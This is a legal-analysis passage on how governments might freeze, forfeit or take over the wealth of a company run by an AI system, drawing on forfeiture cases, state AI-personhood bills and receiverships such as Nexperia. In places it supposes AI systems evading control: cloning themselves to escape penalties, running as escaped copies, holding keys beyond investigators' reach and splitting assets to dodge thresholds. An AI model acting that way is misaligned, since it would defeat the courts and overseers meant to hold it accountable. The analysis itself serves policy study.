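A claimant must swear to the claim under penalty of perjury, which software cannot do. The example firm's human member could sign for it. In a memberless LLC, perhaps nobody would have the authority to sign, unless the operating agreement allowed the software to appoint a human agent. If no one signed, the government would win by default, so the lack of a responsible human would help it here, although it makes many other remedies harder to enforce.

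### Proceeds, tools and mixed money

Property is usually forfeited as either the proceeds of an offence or facilitating property. Proceeds are what the offender gained, including anything bought with it. Facilitating property is what the offender used, such as a van that carried drugs or a server that sent fraudulent emails. Section 983 requires facilitating property to have a "substantial connection" with the offence. The server would meet that test, but an office printer probably would not.

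Proceeds are hard to identify once they are mixed with other money in an account. Suppose $3m of the example firm's $12m in deposits came from defrauding customers and $9m from honest sales. The firm spends $6m, then another $5m, and then receives $11m from new, honest sales. How much of the fraud money is still in the account depends on the accounting rule used.

| Rule | After spending $6m (balance $6m) | After spending $5m more (balance $1m) | After receiving $11m (balance $12m) |
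|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty money leaves last | $3m | $1m | $1m |
| Each payment is a quarter dirty | $1.5m | $0.25m | $0.25m |
| Dirty money leaves first | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The government does not necessarily lose under the last rule, because it can trace the $3m to whatever the firm bought first. If the firm bought cloud credits, prosecutors could seek to forfeit the unused ones, although a provider that had sold them in good faith would keep the payment. In *United States v. Banco Cafetero Panama* (1986), a federal appeals court in New York let the government choose the rule that suited its case.

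Congress later made tracing unnecessary for recent offences. Under section 984 of Title 18, if the government sues within a year of the offence, it can take an equal sum from the same bank account, even if other money has replaced the original. In the example, it could take the full $3m from the final balance of $12m. After a year it would have to trace the money again, and under the rule most favourable to it, it could trace $1m to the account.

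Money laundering law also covers property "involved in" the offence, as well as the proceeds. If the firm had mixed the $9m with the $3m to hide where the $3m came from, prosecutors could ask for all $12m. They would have to show that the clean $9m helped with the concealment, since keeping both sums in one account is not enough. A company whose AI system pooled all its receipts for convenience would have a reasonable defence.

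### Making the holder explain

Since 2018 British law has allowed the High Court to make an unexplained wealth order, which requires someone to say how they obtained property worth more than £50,000. The court needs reasonable grounds to suspect either that the person's known lawful income could not have paid for the property or, since a reform in 2022, that it came from unlawful conduct. The person must also be a foreign politician or official, or a close associate of one, or there must be reasonable grounds to suspect a connection with serious crime.

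The order does not itself transfer property, but if the person ignores it without a reasonable excuse, the law presumes that the property came from crime. The authorities can then use that presumption in a separate lawsuit to recover the property. The presumption could apply to an AI-run company if nobody responded to the order on its behalf. The 2022 reform also lets the court address an order to a company's officers, who may know more about the property than its nominal owner.

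The first orders, in 2018, were against Zamira Hajiyeva, the wife of a jailed Azerbaijani banker, over a house in Knightsbridge and a golf club in Berkshire. The authorities recovered most of the value of the two properties only in 2024. In 2020 a judge cancelled three other orders, over London houses linked to the family of Kazakhstan's former president, after the occupants explained the ownership in detail. She held that complicated offshore ownership is not by itself a sign of wrongdoing. That reasoning would protect a network of LLCs run by one AI system if its structure were the only suspicious thing about it.

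The European Union's Directive 2024/1260 requires member states to allow the confiscation of unexplained wealth and to put this into national law by 23 November 2026. A court may confiscate property that investigators identified in a criminal case, even if it cannot convict the holder of the underlying offence. The court must be satisfied that the property came from offences that were committed within a criminal organisation and could produce a substantial profit. It can consider whether the property's value is far out of proportion to the holder's lawful income, whether the property has a plausible lawful source and whether the holder has links to members of the organisation.

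The directive leaves the final burden of proof with the state, although that burden is easier to meet if the holder offers no explanation. Neither law is much use against a firm that can document its income. The example firm could produce invoices, bank statements and perhaps a log of every sale, and an AI system might keep better records than most human managers.

### 127,271 bitcoin

On 14 October 2025 American prosecutors sued 127,271 bitcoin, worth about $15bn. The Justice Department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* calls it the largest forfeiture action in the department's history. Prosecutors allege that Chen Zhi, the founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, ran compounds where trafficked workers had to carry out investment frauds. Chen's associates allegedly split the profits among scores of cryptocurrency addresses,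 then recombined them to hide their origin. The department's *Verified Complaint in Rem* names the coins as "Defendants In Rem", much as the 1828 case named the casks.

Chen had kept the coins in self-custody, so no bank or exchange could hand them over. By the time prosecutors sued, the coins were already in US custody, and the government has not explained how it obtained them. VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ* reports that hackers took 127,272 bitcoin, almost exactly the number prosecutors sought, from Prince Group's mining operation LuBian within two hours on 29 December 2020. Chen and the company sent about 1,500 messages over the blockchain offering a reward for the coins' return, but got no reply. A Chinese government cybersecurity agency has accused the United States of the theft. CryptoPotato's *US Seeks Forfeiture of $14.2B Bitcoin Linked to Pig-Butchering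 Kingpin Chen Zhi* cites the blockchain investigator ZachXBT, who pointed out that about two years earlier researchers had listed the same wallets as having exposed private keys.

Whoever first moved the coins needed the private keys but not a court judgment. The judgment will settle who has title. If Chen had still held the only copies of the keys, he could have gone on spending the coins even after a court declared them the property of the United States. When a token has an issuer, the state can also obtain it through the issuer. In a smaller 2025 case, according to a Justice Department complaint, the FBI obtained about $868,000 in stablecoins at two addresses through Tether, which had issued them.

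The American government holds the bitcoin, but its ownership is still disputed. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, but the American case continued without him because the defendant was the bitcoin, as Cioffi (2026) explains in *Byteing Back*. In March Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the government could not link the coins to any crime. Prosecutors replied that he had no standing to contest it. Victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001, who have judgments against Iran, also claim the coins on the theory that LuBian was an Iranian operation, according to Protos' *9/11 victims claim bitcoins seized from Chinese-Iranian mining pool*. VnExpress reports that there are dozens of claimants in all and that the coins' value has fallen to about $9bn.

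A British case has taken longer still. In late 2018, police in London seized devices that gave access to more than 61,000 bitcoin, which Zhimin Qian had bought with money from an investment fraud in China. A court sentenced her to 11 years and eight months in prison in November 2025. According to The Block's *UK High Court rules Chinese law governs claims* (2026), a judge ruled in October 2026 that Chinese law decides whether the defrauded investors own any of the coins, and the investors still have to prove that they do. The seizure was enough to remove Qian's economic power, because she has not been able to spend the coins in the eight years since.

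For the example firm's $4m in bitcoin, then, the search for the key matters more than the lawsuit. Investigators who found a copy of the key would have to move the coins before the software did. They could offer the human member a shorter sentence in exchange for the key, but he may never have had it, and they could not make the software the same offer.

### Arresting software like a ship

Leibo and colleagues propose treating ownerless AI agents like ships so that courts have something they can reliably seize. They describe maritime law as personifying the vessel so that there is always a defendant. On Alexander and colleagues' account, this misdescribes the procedure, because a court that arrests a ship gains power over an object and does not turn it into a person. The disagreement matters little for seizing money, since a court could hear a case against the Prince Group coins without treating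 them as legal persons, and the same would be true of an agent's bank balance.

Ship arrest is also narrower than forfeiture. It usually secures a private claim, such as one for a collision or unpaid fuel. If the court sells the ship, the claimants get what they are owed and any surplus goes to the owner. The owner can normally free the ship before a sale by depositing security. An ownerless agent that had caused $1m of damage could deposit $1m from its operating capital and resume operating with the rest. The arrest would compensate the victim but would take the whole $40m only if the damage were that large.

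The "arrest" of the software itself would achieve little if other copies were running elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare an agent that clones itself to escape a penalty with a "phoenix company", which closes to avoid its debts and reopens under another name.

They propose requiring agents to hold a registered title to do business, and a court could seize that title. Base models, the large general-purpose models that agents are built on, would check the register and refuse to serve an agent that had lost its title. Other agents would have to refuse to trade with it or risk penalties. The system might also let others seize the agent's assets without liability, much as medieval courts withdrew the law's protection from outlaws. That would help courts enforce judgments, but it would also reward people for breaking into the accounts of any agent that had lost its registration,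 even by mistake.

Registration relies on the few, easily identified companies that supply base models, and Leibo and colleagues assume that these companies already obey the law. An agent that ran a freely downloadable model on its own servers would not need them. It would lose the customers and suppliers who checked the register, but could keep trading with the others.

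## The missing legal ground for taking lawfully earned wealth

Forfeiture requires an offence, and the example firm may never have committed one. Suppose it earned its $40m by selling software to satisfied customers, it pays its taxes and suppliers on time, and its one human member is an American rather than the foreign national in the earlier example.

A court usually appoints a receiver or dissolves a company at the request of an owner, a creditor or a regulator. This firm has a contented owner and no unpaid creditors, and no regulator has a complaint against it. Freezing or forfeiting its assets requires separate legal grounds, which are also missing on the facts described.

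### Sanctions and the foreign-interest rule

Judges rarely question a president's declaration of an emergency under IEEPA, and a president who wanted to freeze the firm's assets might point to foreign-made AI models or foreign cyberattacks. But the president can block property only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in it, and this foreign-interest rule would be harder to overcome.

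Courts have interpreted the rule broadly. In December 2001 OFAC blocked the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, while it investigated possible links to terrorism. The charity objected that it was an American corporation and owned the money. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Chicago let the freeze stand because the people meant to benefit from the money were abroad, even though the charity held legal title.

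The example firm's profits go to an American. Software is not a national of any country, even if the AI system runs on computers abroad. A foreign company runs the building where the firm keeps its $5m of servers. That company has an interest in the hosting contract, so the president could probably block the contract and the payments under it. The firm could still spend the $12m in its American bank account. A foreign investor with even a small stake might change this, since the statute refers to "any interest". However, under Delaware law an LLC's property belongs to the company, not to its members.

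### Clean money in a criminal case

Even a firm that has committed an offence keeps some protection for its untainted assets, meaning assets unconnected to the offence. The leading case is *Luis v. United States* (2016). Prosecutors accused Sila Luis of health-care fraud worth about $45m. She had spent most of the proceeds and had about $2m left from other sources. The court froze the $2m under a federal statute on banking and health-care offences that allowed it to freeze property of equal value, although she needed the money to pay her lawyers.

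The Supreme Court ruled that the freeze violated her constitutional right to choose her own lawyer. Justice Breyer, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said the government may have a better claim than the defendant to the proceeds of a crime, but this money was hers "pure and simple". The ruling protects only what a defendant needs for reasonable legal fees, so the example firm could use it to keep paying lawyers but not to buy compute.

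Limits in the forfeiture statutes would protect more of the firm's money. Outside banking and health care cases, most federal appeals courts do not let prosecutors freeze substitute property before conviction. In the earlier example of $3m from fraud mixed with $9m from honest sales, the firm could therefore keep spending the $9m during the case, unless prosecutors had grounds for a laundering charge that covered it.

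### Freezing a debtor's money before judgment

Someone with a private claim against the firm might ask a federal judge to freeze its assets until trial, but the U.S. Supreme Court restricted judges' power to do this in *Grupo Mexicano De Desarrollo, S.A. v. Alliance Bond Fund, Inc.* (1999). Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, a Mexican holding company, had sold investment funds unsecured notes, which gave them no claim on any particular asset, and then missed an interest payment. The funds demanded the whole debt and persuaded a judge to stop the company from using up its remaining assets. The judge had found that the funds were "almost certain" to win, and that without an order they might be unable to collect.

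The Supreme Court reversed the order by five votes to four. Justice Scalia's majority opinion held that federal judges have only the equitable powers that English courts had in 1789, and that those courts would not interfere with a debtor's property before a judgment had established the debt. Justice Ginsburg's dissent in *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, S. A. v. Alliance Bond Fund, Inc* relied on judges' long-standing discretion to keep things as they are while a case is pending. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* had also supported the funds.

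The federal appeals court in New York has since applied the ruling more widely. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *The Second Circuit Extends Grupo Mexicano to Bar Pre-Judgment Asset Freezes*, a claimant there needs a lien or an equitable claim to get a freeze before judgment, meaning a right to particular assets rather than just to a sum of money. Many states, however, allow attachment, which ties up a defendant's property before judgment on grounds set out in a statute, and federal courts can use it too. Congress can also give government agencies wider powers, as it did in the statute that prosecutors used against Luis.

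All of these routes, including the English freezing injunction, start with a claim against the defendant. If a firm pays its debts and has harmed nobody, no one has grounds to sue it.

### Paying for what the state takes

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In a 2015 case about raisin growers' crops, the Supreme Court confirmed that the clause protects movable property as well as land. The government can therefore take property from someone who has done nothing wrong, but it must pay for it.

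Compensation defeats the purpose if the aim is to make the firm poorer. Taking $12m in cash would cost the government $12m. If it took the $5m of servers, assuming they were in the United States, the firm could spend the compensation on new ones. A compulsory purchase would be useful only for removing a capability the firm could not easily replace, such as a large data centre with a grid connection that took years to obtain, and the firm would still keep its wealth.

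Courts do not treat a valid forfeiture as a taking, because the government acquires the property through its power to punish or prevent offences. But if Congress simply declared that AI-controlled wealth belongs to the Treasury, a court would very probably call that a taking and order compensation.

A tax is different, since the government does not compensate people for ordinary taxes. Congress could set a higher income tax for firms run by AI systems without accusing any of them of an offence. That would slow their growth but leave them with most of what they had already earned. The constitutional rules for a tax on the wealth itself are unsettled. The Constitution requires the government to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether a federal wealth tax is a direct tax.

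### Offences an honest business can commit

A prosecutor who wanted to stop the firm might look for a technical offence in how it operates, such as in how it opened its bank account. American banks must ask a new business customer to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it and one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. The example firm's member could truthfully name himself as the owner. But if he also claimed to manage the firm, despite having taken no part in its decisions, the prosecutor might call that a knowingly false statement to a bank, which is a federal crime.

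But the money in the account came from customers who received what they paid for. A court would probably not treat it as the proceeds of the lie, so the member might go to prison while the firm kept its $12m. The bank could close the account, but it would have to return the balance. The government could not use its own register of company owners in a similar way, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it.

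Unlicensed money transmission is a greater danger. Anyone who knowingly runs a business that moves other people's money without a required state licence commits a federal crime, even if they don't know the business needs one. The government can forfeit any property involved in the offence, including money that customers earned honestly. A firm that spends only its own money is not a transmitter. But if the AI system began collecting payments for clients and passing them on to the clients' suppliers in stablecoins, the firm might become one before any human noticed. Forfeiture would cover the money that passed through this service, but not automatically the firm's servers or its other earnings.

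Tax law can give the government a claim without a criminal conviction. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) normally ignores an LLC with one member and treats its income as the owner's. Suppose the AI system left $10m of profit out of the records the owner used for his tax return. At the top federal rate of 37%, he would owe $3.7m. If the government proved that he intended to evade tax, a 75% penalty would add nearly $2.8m. When the IRS believes that a taxpayer is about to hide or move assets, it can demand the tax at once and seize property before a court has ruled, although the taxpayer can get quick judicial review.

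The total would be about $6.5m plus interest, roughly a sixth of the firm's wealth. The member would owe this debt, so the IRS would ordinarily have to pursue his stake in the LLC, not the LLC's bank account. The government may not use a tax debt to take more than the taxpayer owes. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against a Minnesota county that had sold a woman's flat for $40,000 to settle a $15,000 debt and kept the difference.

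The state could use any of these offences against a careless firm, and investigators who looked hard enough might find one in many ordinary businesses. But an AI system that kept good records and took legal advice could avoid them all.

### Whether the developer owns the earnings

A private company might have a better claim than the state. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that much of what an "orphan" AI earns belongs to its developer. He imagines that Parent, Inc. builds a program, Orphan AI, to search patent databases for inventions that could link existing ones, and tells it to generate profit. The program finds several such inventions, sets up a company, Orphan, Inc., and sells medical software that depends on them.

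Fagan doubts that current law would let the program form such a company. Even if it did, he argues, Orphan, Inc. would be infringing Parent's intellectual property, and its output "essentially belongs to Parent" insofar as the software's value depends completely on Parent's patents. Parent could claim damages and ask a court to stop the sales.

The damages might be much less than Orphan, Inc. had earned. The patent statute that Fagan cites guarantees the patent's owner at least a reasonable royalty, which is usually a fraction of sales. A 5% royalty on $40m of sales would be $2m. In his example, no patent applications had been filed for the inventions when Orphan AI began to exploit them, so Parent might have to rely on trade-secret law, which can allow recovery of an infringer's profits.

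To decide who owns the whole business, Fagan uses accession, the rule that gives a new thing to the owner of something closely connected with it. A calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest on a deposit normally belongs to the owner of the deposit. When goods from two owners are combined into one product, the product belongs to whoever supplied the more valuable part. Fagan thinks Parent's contribution was greater because Orphan AI could not have functioned without it.

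Fagan accepts that autonomous software does not fit neatly into any established category. A calf needs its mother, whereas an AI system can run indefinitely, far from its developer, and the philosopher David Hume thought that a thing's separate existence could matter in deciding who owns it. Fagan decides by asking which rule would benefit society more. Developers would invest less in such systems if they could not keep the profits, so he would give Parent all the earnings instead of dividing them.

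That argument is weaker when a system escapes by accident. By Fagan's own account, a developer who never expected to lose track of its software would have built it anyway, so it does not need the reward. Parent would still be a better owner than nobody, because it can be taxed and sued.

Unlike Orphan, Inc., the example firm uses its AI system with the developer's permission. The large AI companies' standard business terms give customers the rights in a model's output. A developer could sue if the firm broke those terms, for example by using the output to train a competing model, but it could not claim the firm's honest earnings merely because its model had produced them. Fagan's argument would be stronger if the system were a stolen or runaway copy. Even then, the wealth would go to the developer, and the government could not make the developer sue.

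When nobody can trace an AI system to its developer, Fagan would use first possession, the rule that gives a wild animal to whoever captures it. If the system ran on a company's private servers, he would normally give it to that company. If it ran on a public cloud, it would go to the first person to get decrypted access and take control, and the government could offer a bounty if the system were not worth the effort. This would be a new use of an old rule, which applies only to things without an owner. Everything the example firm has belongs to the LLC, so breaking into its accounts to take the money would be theft.

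### State laws on AI personhood and ownership

Some American state legislators have tried to settle in advance whether an AI system can be a legal person or own property. Idaho denied AI systems personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (June 2026). The article lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but the bill had become law that April. It passed 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, and excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person". Corporations still count as persons, according to LegiPlex, another tracker.

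These laws were mainly about blame. Cody Maynard, who sponsored a similar bill in Oklahoma, wanted to ensure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", he said in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). His bill passed the state House but died in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026). The bill would not have changed the legal status of existing companies. None of these measures gives the state a claim to money that an LLC owns.

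The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in September 2025, would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including bank accounts and digital assets, and from serving as a company's director or manager. All assets that an AI system generates or manages "shall be attributed to the person responsible" for developing, deploying or operating it. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* contains nearly the same rules.

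Neither state has passed its bill. Missouri's legislators ended their 2026 session without regulating AI, according to KCUR's *Missouri lawmakers likely will try property tax reform again* (2026). Ohio's bill is in a House committee chaired by its sponsor, Thad Claggett. After the November 2026 election, he said none of the eight AI bills before the committee was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*.

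| State | Effect on an AI system | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Cannot be a legal person | Law since 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Tennessee | Not a "person" in the state's statutes | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Could not be a legal person | Died in May 2026 |
| Missouri | Could not own property or manage a company; its assets would belong to a responsible person | Not passed in the 2026 session |
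| Ohio | The same as in Missouri | In committee in late 2026 |

Ohio's attribution rule would identify an owner but would not create a ground for seizure, and the bill contains no power to freeze or forfeit anything. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the state's legislators, lists the ban on AI ownership and the liability rules but no such power. If the bill applied to the example firm, the responsible person could be the LLC, which operates the system. In that case nothing would change, because the LLC already owns the $40m.

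The wording also fits the member who deployed the system and the AI company that developed it, and the bill gives none of the three priority. Read literally, it could give $40m to a developer whose only connection with the firm was selling it access to a model. Fagan, by contrast, requires the earnings to depend on what the developer contributed.

Legally attributing a self-custodied wallet to a particular person would still help in some cases, because that person's creditors, the tax authorities or OFAC could then treat the coins as his. They would first need a claim against him, and a blameless owner would keep the coins.

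The ban on AI managers would do little more. The bill would void an AI's appointment but sets no specific penalty for making one. Courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal arrangements, and the example firm was formed in Delaware. Even if Ohio's rule applied, the member could comply by serving as manager in name only.

### Nobody to sue

Some critics think these bills would hurt the people they are meant to protect. *Open Letter to Ohio House Reps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines that an AI agent whose deployer is dead or anonymous harms people in Ohio. The agent admits fault, has enough bitcoin to cover the damage and promises to obey the court. Under House Bill 469 nobody could sue it, because it would not be a person and any attempt to hold it liable would be void.

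A commenter replied that a case with an anonymous deployer is an unsolved crime, like a computer virus whose author the police cannot find. He compared bitcoin guarded by a language model to a suitcase of money in a lake, which the lake does not own. The letter's author answered that a lake cannot choose to send the suitcase to the victims, whereas the agent can send the coins.

The objection has limited force against the bill itself. Courts already do not let people sue software, so the bill would not take away any remedy that victims have now, and it would not stop the agent from paying voluntarily. If the deployer had died, the attribution rule would probably make the coins part of his estate, which the victims could sue, though the estate might not have the key. An anonymous deployer is a harder case, because the rule would attribute the coins to an unknown person and the victims would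 have nobody to name in a lawsuit. A legislature could let them sue the wallet, as claimants can sue a ship, but the Ohio bill contains no such procedure.

For the example firm the question hardly arises. Its victims could sue the LLC whether or not the law recognised the software.

### What a new statute would have to define

A legislature that wanted to take lawfully earned wealth controlled by AI systems would have to create a new legal ground. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, notes that no jurisdiction has yet enacted a law aimed specifically at AI systems that form companies.

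The statute would first need to define AI control. Ohio's definition of AI covers any software that simulates "humanlike cognitive functions", including problem solving, and produces outputs by methods that include "rules-based logic". That might include a program that reorders stock for a shop. A test based on who makes the decisions in practice would be closer to the concern, but it could cover an index fund, which holds other people's savings and buys whatever a published formula requires. Few legislators would want to seize the bank account of a business like Fagan's example, an automated email newsletter that gathers articles, sends them out and collects subscriptions by itself.

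When Missouri's senators considered a bill much like House Bill 1769, a representative of the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that unclear definitions could lead to lawsuits against companies that develop AI tools, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). Such vagueness would do more harm in a statute that allowed seizure.

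Narrower definitions are easier to evade. If the law exempted firms in which a human approves each large payment, the example firm's member could approve them all without reading them. The statute would have to define real approval, perhaps by requiring that the person understand the payment and be able to refuse it without losing his position. A minimum size of, say, $10m would spare small businesses, but an AI system could stay below it by dividing $40m equally among five LLCs with unrelated owners.

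The statute would also have to say what makes the wealth liable to seizure. If AI control alone were enough, a court would probably require compensation. A better model is the law on money transmission, under which a business risks forfeiture only if it operates without a licence. A legislature could likewise require every firm run by an AI system to register, name a human with the power to stop it and report its assets.

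Such a duty might resemble Brensing's proposal, which would let an AI system run an operating company only inside a holding company that humans control and that bears the ultimate liability. A court would then have a human-run company to address, and the humans could reverse the arrangement. The proposal is untested, though he reports that a pilot using European limited companies is being prepared.

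The penalty for ignoring such a duty would be limited. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to fly out of the United States with $357,144 without reporting it. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. The government wanted all of it, but in 1998 the Supreme Court held that forfeiting all of it would be an excessive fine for a failure to report. A firm that did nothing worse than fail to register might therefore lose only a small part of its $40m. A government could seek more if the firm had used its unregistered status to hide a danger, but it would have to prove the danger.

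A state that passed such a law might also have to defend it against the federal government. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 against state-by-state regulation of AI, and KBIA reports that his administration set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. A federal statute would avoid that conflict and would cover companies that moved their registration from one state to another.

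## Putting a running firm under a receiver or trustee

No law lets a state simply take the example firm's honest earnings, but a state might be able to put a receiver in charge of the firm and leave the money with its owner. The receiver, whom some statutes call a trustee, an administrator or a conservator, decides what to pay, what to sell and whom to employ.

A freeze only stops the old management from spending, but a receiver replaces it and can keep the business open, pay staff and collect debts. Receivership also covers what the firm already owns, including its models, code and customer contracts, because the receiver takes over the company itself.

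Bankruptcy is a procedure for paying creditors in an order fixed by law. In an American reorganisation the old managers normally stay in charge, unless the court finds fraud, gross mismanagement or a similar cause and appoints a trustee. A receivership doesn't require the firm to be insolvent, and it can begin the day someone requests it.

### Who can ask, and what the order gives

In the United States, a regulator, a lender with a mortgage over the firm's property or a co-owner in a deadlocked company can ask a court for a receiver. An ordinary creditor usually can't, and the Supreme Court held in 1923 that a creditor without a lien or a court judgment has no right to a receiver in federal court. Judges regard receivership as drastic, so they consider whether there is evidence of fraud or serious mismanagement, whether property is in danger of disappearing, and whether a milder remedy would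 work. A judge can appoint a receiver before hearing from the owner if persuaded that a warning would defeat the purpose.

The order typically gives the receiver all the powers of the firm's managers. Anyone holding the firm's money or records must hand them over, and the court can punish interference as contempt. To control property in another federal district, the receiver must file copies of the complaint and the order there within ten days. The costs of the receivership come out of the firm's assets, and anything left after creditors and victims are paid goes to the owners.

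### A fraud and a bank run

On 16 February 2009 a federal judge in Dallas appointed the lawyer Ralph Janvey as receiver for the companies of Allen Stanford, a Texas financier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, had accused Stanford of fraud. His bank in Antigua had sold about $7bn of certificates of deposit and used money from new investors to repay earlier ones.

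The receivership stopped the scheme at once, and Janvey got control of the American companies within a day. Recovering the money took far longer because Stanford had spent most of it, and much of what the investors got back came from lawsuits against outsiders. In early 2023, fourteen years after Janvey's appointment, five banks agreed to pay about $1.6bn to settle claims that they had helped the fraud. Antigua had appointed its own liquidators, and the English courts recognised them, not Janvey, as the Antiguan bank's representatives.

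Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology companies, failed within two days in March 2023. On 9 March customers tried to withdraw $42bn. The next morning California's banking regulator closed the bank and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, as receiver. An FDIC receivership is stronger than the ordinary kind because, by statute, the FDIC immediately takes over the rights and powers of the bank, its shareholders and its directors, and courts may not restrain it from using them.

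The FDIC moved the business to a temporary bank, which opened on Monday 13 March with a new chief executive. First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, took over the deposits and loans two weeks later. The FDIC estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $20bn. It also reportedly offered staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their salary, since it needed people who knew how the bank ran. It could act quickly because its examiners already had access to banks' records and it had closed hundreds of banks before. No agency has comparable information about an unregulated software firm.

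### Gazprom Germania

Gazprom Germania, a German subsidiary of the Russian gas company Gazprom, controlled gas traders and Germany's largest gas storage site. At the end of March 2022, five weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom announced that it had given up the subsidiary. The new owner, whose identity was unclear, had ordered the subsidiary's liquidation. On 4 April the German economy ministry appointed the federal network regulator as trustee until the end of September. The trustee took over the shareholders' voting rights and could dismiss managers.

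The ministry relied on foreign trade law, under which a buyer from outside the EU needed approval to acquire such a company. This buyer did not have it. Nobody had to prove an offence, but the ministry could use this law only because the company had a foreign owner and mattered to the country's gas supply.

In May 2022 Russia banned its companies from dealing with Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries, which cut off much of their gas. The trustee had to buy replacements at much higher prices, and the German state lent the company billions through a credit line that eventually reached €13.8bn. In November the state cut the old shareholders' capital to nothing and became sole owner of the company, by then renamed Securing Energy for Europe. The trusteeship had kept the gas business running for seven months, but at great public expense because the company's former parent was also its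 main supplier.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became its chief executive. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister concluded that Zhang was moving technology, money and production equipment to a foreign company he controlled outside the Nexperia group. On 30 September he issued an order under the Goods Availability Act that let him block such decisions. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, maintains that the order made the state a supervisor without giving it control.

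The following day, several of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears company disputes. The court granted its first measures the same day, according to the law firm CMS. It suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle* reports that Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in November 2025, objecting that the judges had decided "in a single day" without hearing it.

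The Enterprise Chamber needs only valid reasons to doubt that a company's policy and conduct are correct, not proof of an offence or even of mismanagement. A Dutch company run by an AI system could therefore lose its management on much weaker evidence than forfeiture requires. A public prosecutor can also ask for an inquiry in the public interest. But the court must act in the interest of the company and its business, so it would have to find that the AI system was running the company badly, not merely that the company was becoming too powerful.

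According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the shares still belong to Yuching Holding, Wingtech's subsidiary, which has lost only its voting majority for the duration of the case. It kept control of one share so it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information.

The Dutch court had control of Nexperia's head office within a day, but not of its Chinese operations. Most of the company's silicon wafers come from factories in Germany and Britain, while plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut them into chips and package them. On 4 October China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Two weeks later the Chinese unit told its employees to take orders only from local management, according to Caixin Global's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025).

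Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) accuses its Chinese unit of refusing to pay for wafers, taking the corporate seals that validate documents in China, and telling customers to pay into unauthorised bank accounts. The head office then told customers it would stop supplying wafers directly to its Chinese assembly plant, which had handled about half of its volume before the crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025). Honda and other carmakers had to stop producing some models, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. China began to allow exports again in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in force.

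On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. By then the dispute had spread to the company's computer systems. Nexperia (2026) alleges that from late 2025 the Chinese managers created their own email addresses, removed hard disks from laptops and moved more than 100 machines to a separate network. Caixin Global's *Nexperia Disables China Staff Accounts as Control Dispute Escalates* (2026) reports that on 3 March the head office disabled the accounts of every employee in China, which shut them out of Office 365 and the business software SAP. The Chinese unit called the disruption significant but said three days later that most operations had resumed, according to The Standard's *Nexperias China unit says most operations have resumed*.

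That month the unit also started making chips from 12-inch wafers whose source it did not name, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia dispute deepens as China unit launches independent chip production* (2026). Nexperia is now seeking $2bn in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

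In May Wingtech sued Nexperia in a Dongguan court for CNY8bn (about $1.2bn) and the return of control. In August that court froze CNY2.1bn of assets and the group's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says most breaches carry a fine of €5m per breach or per day, up to €300m in total, as Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports. The Chamber also let its appointees ask investors whether they would buy a stake. Wingtech intends to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

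The appointees concede that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries in practice, and are adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them. Wingtech has also suffered, with its revenue falling by 93% in the first nine months of 2026.

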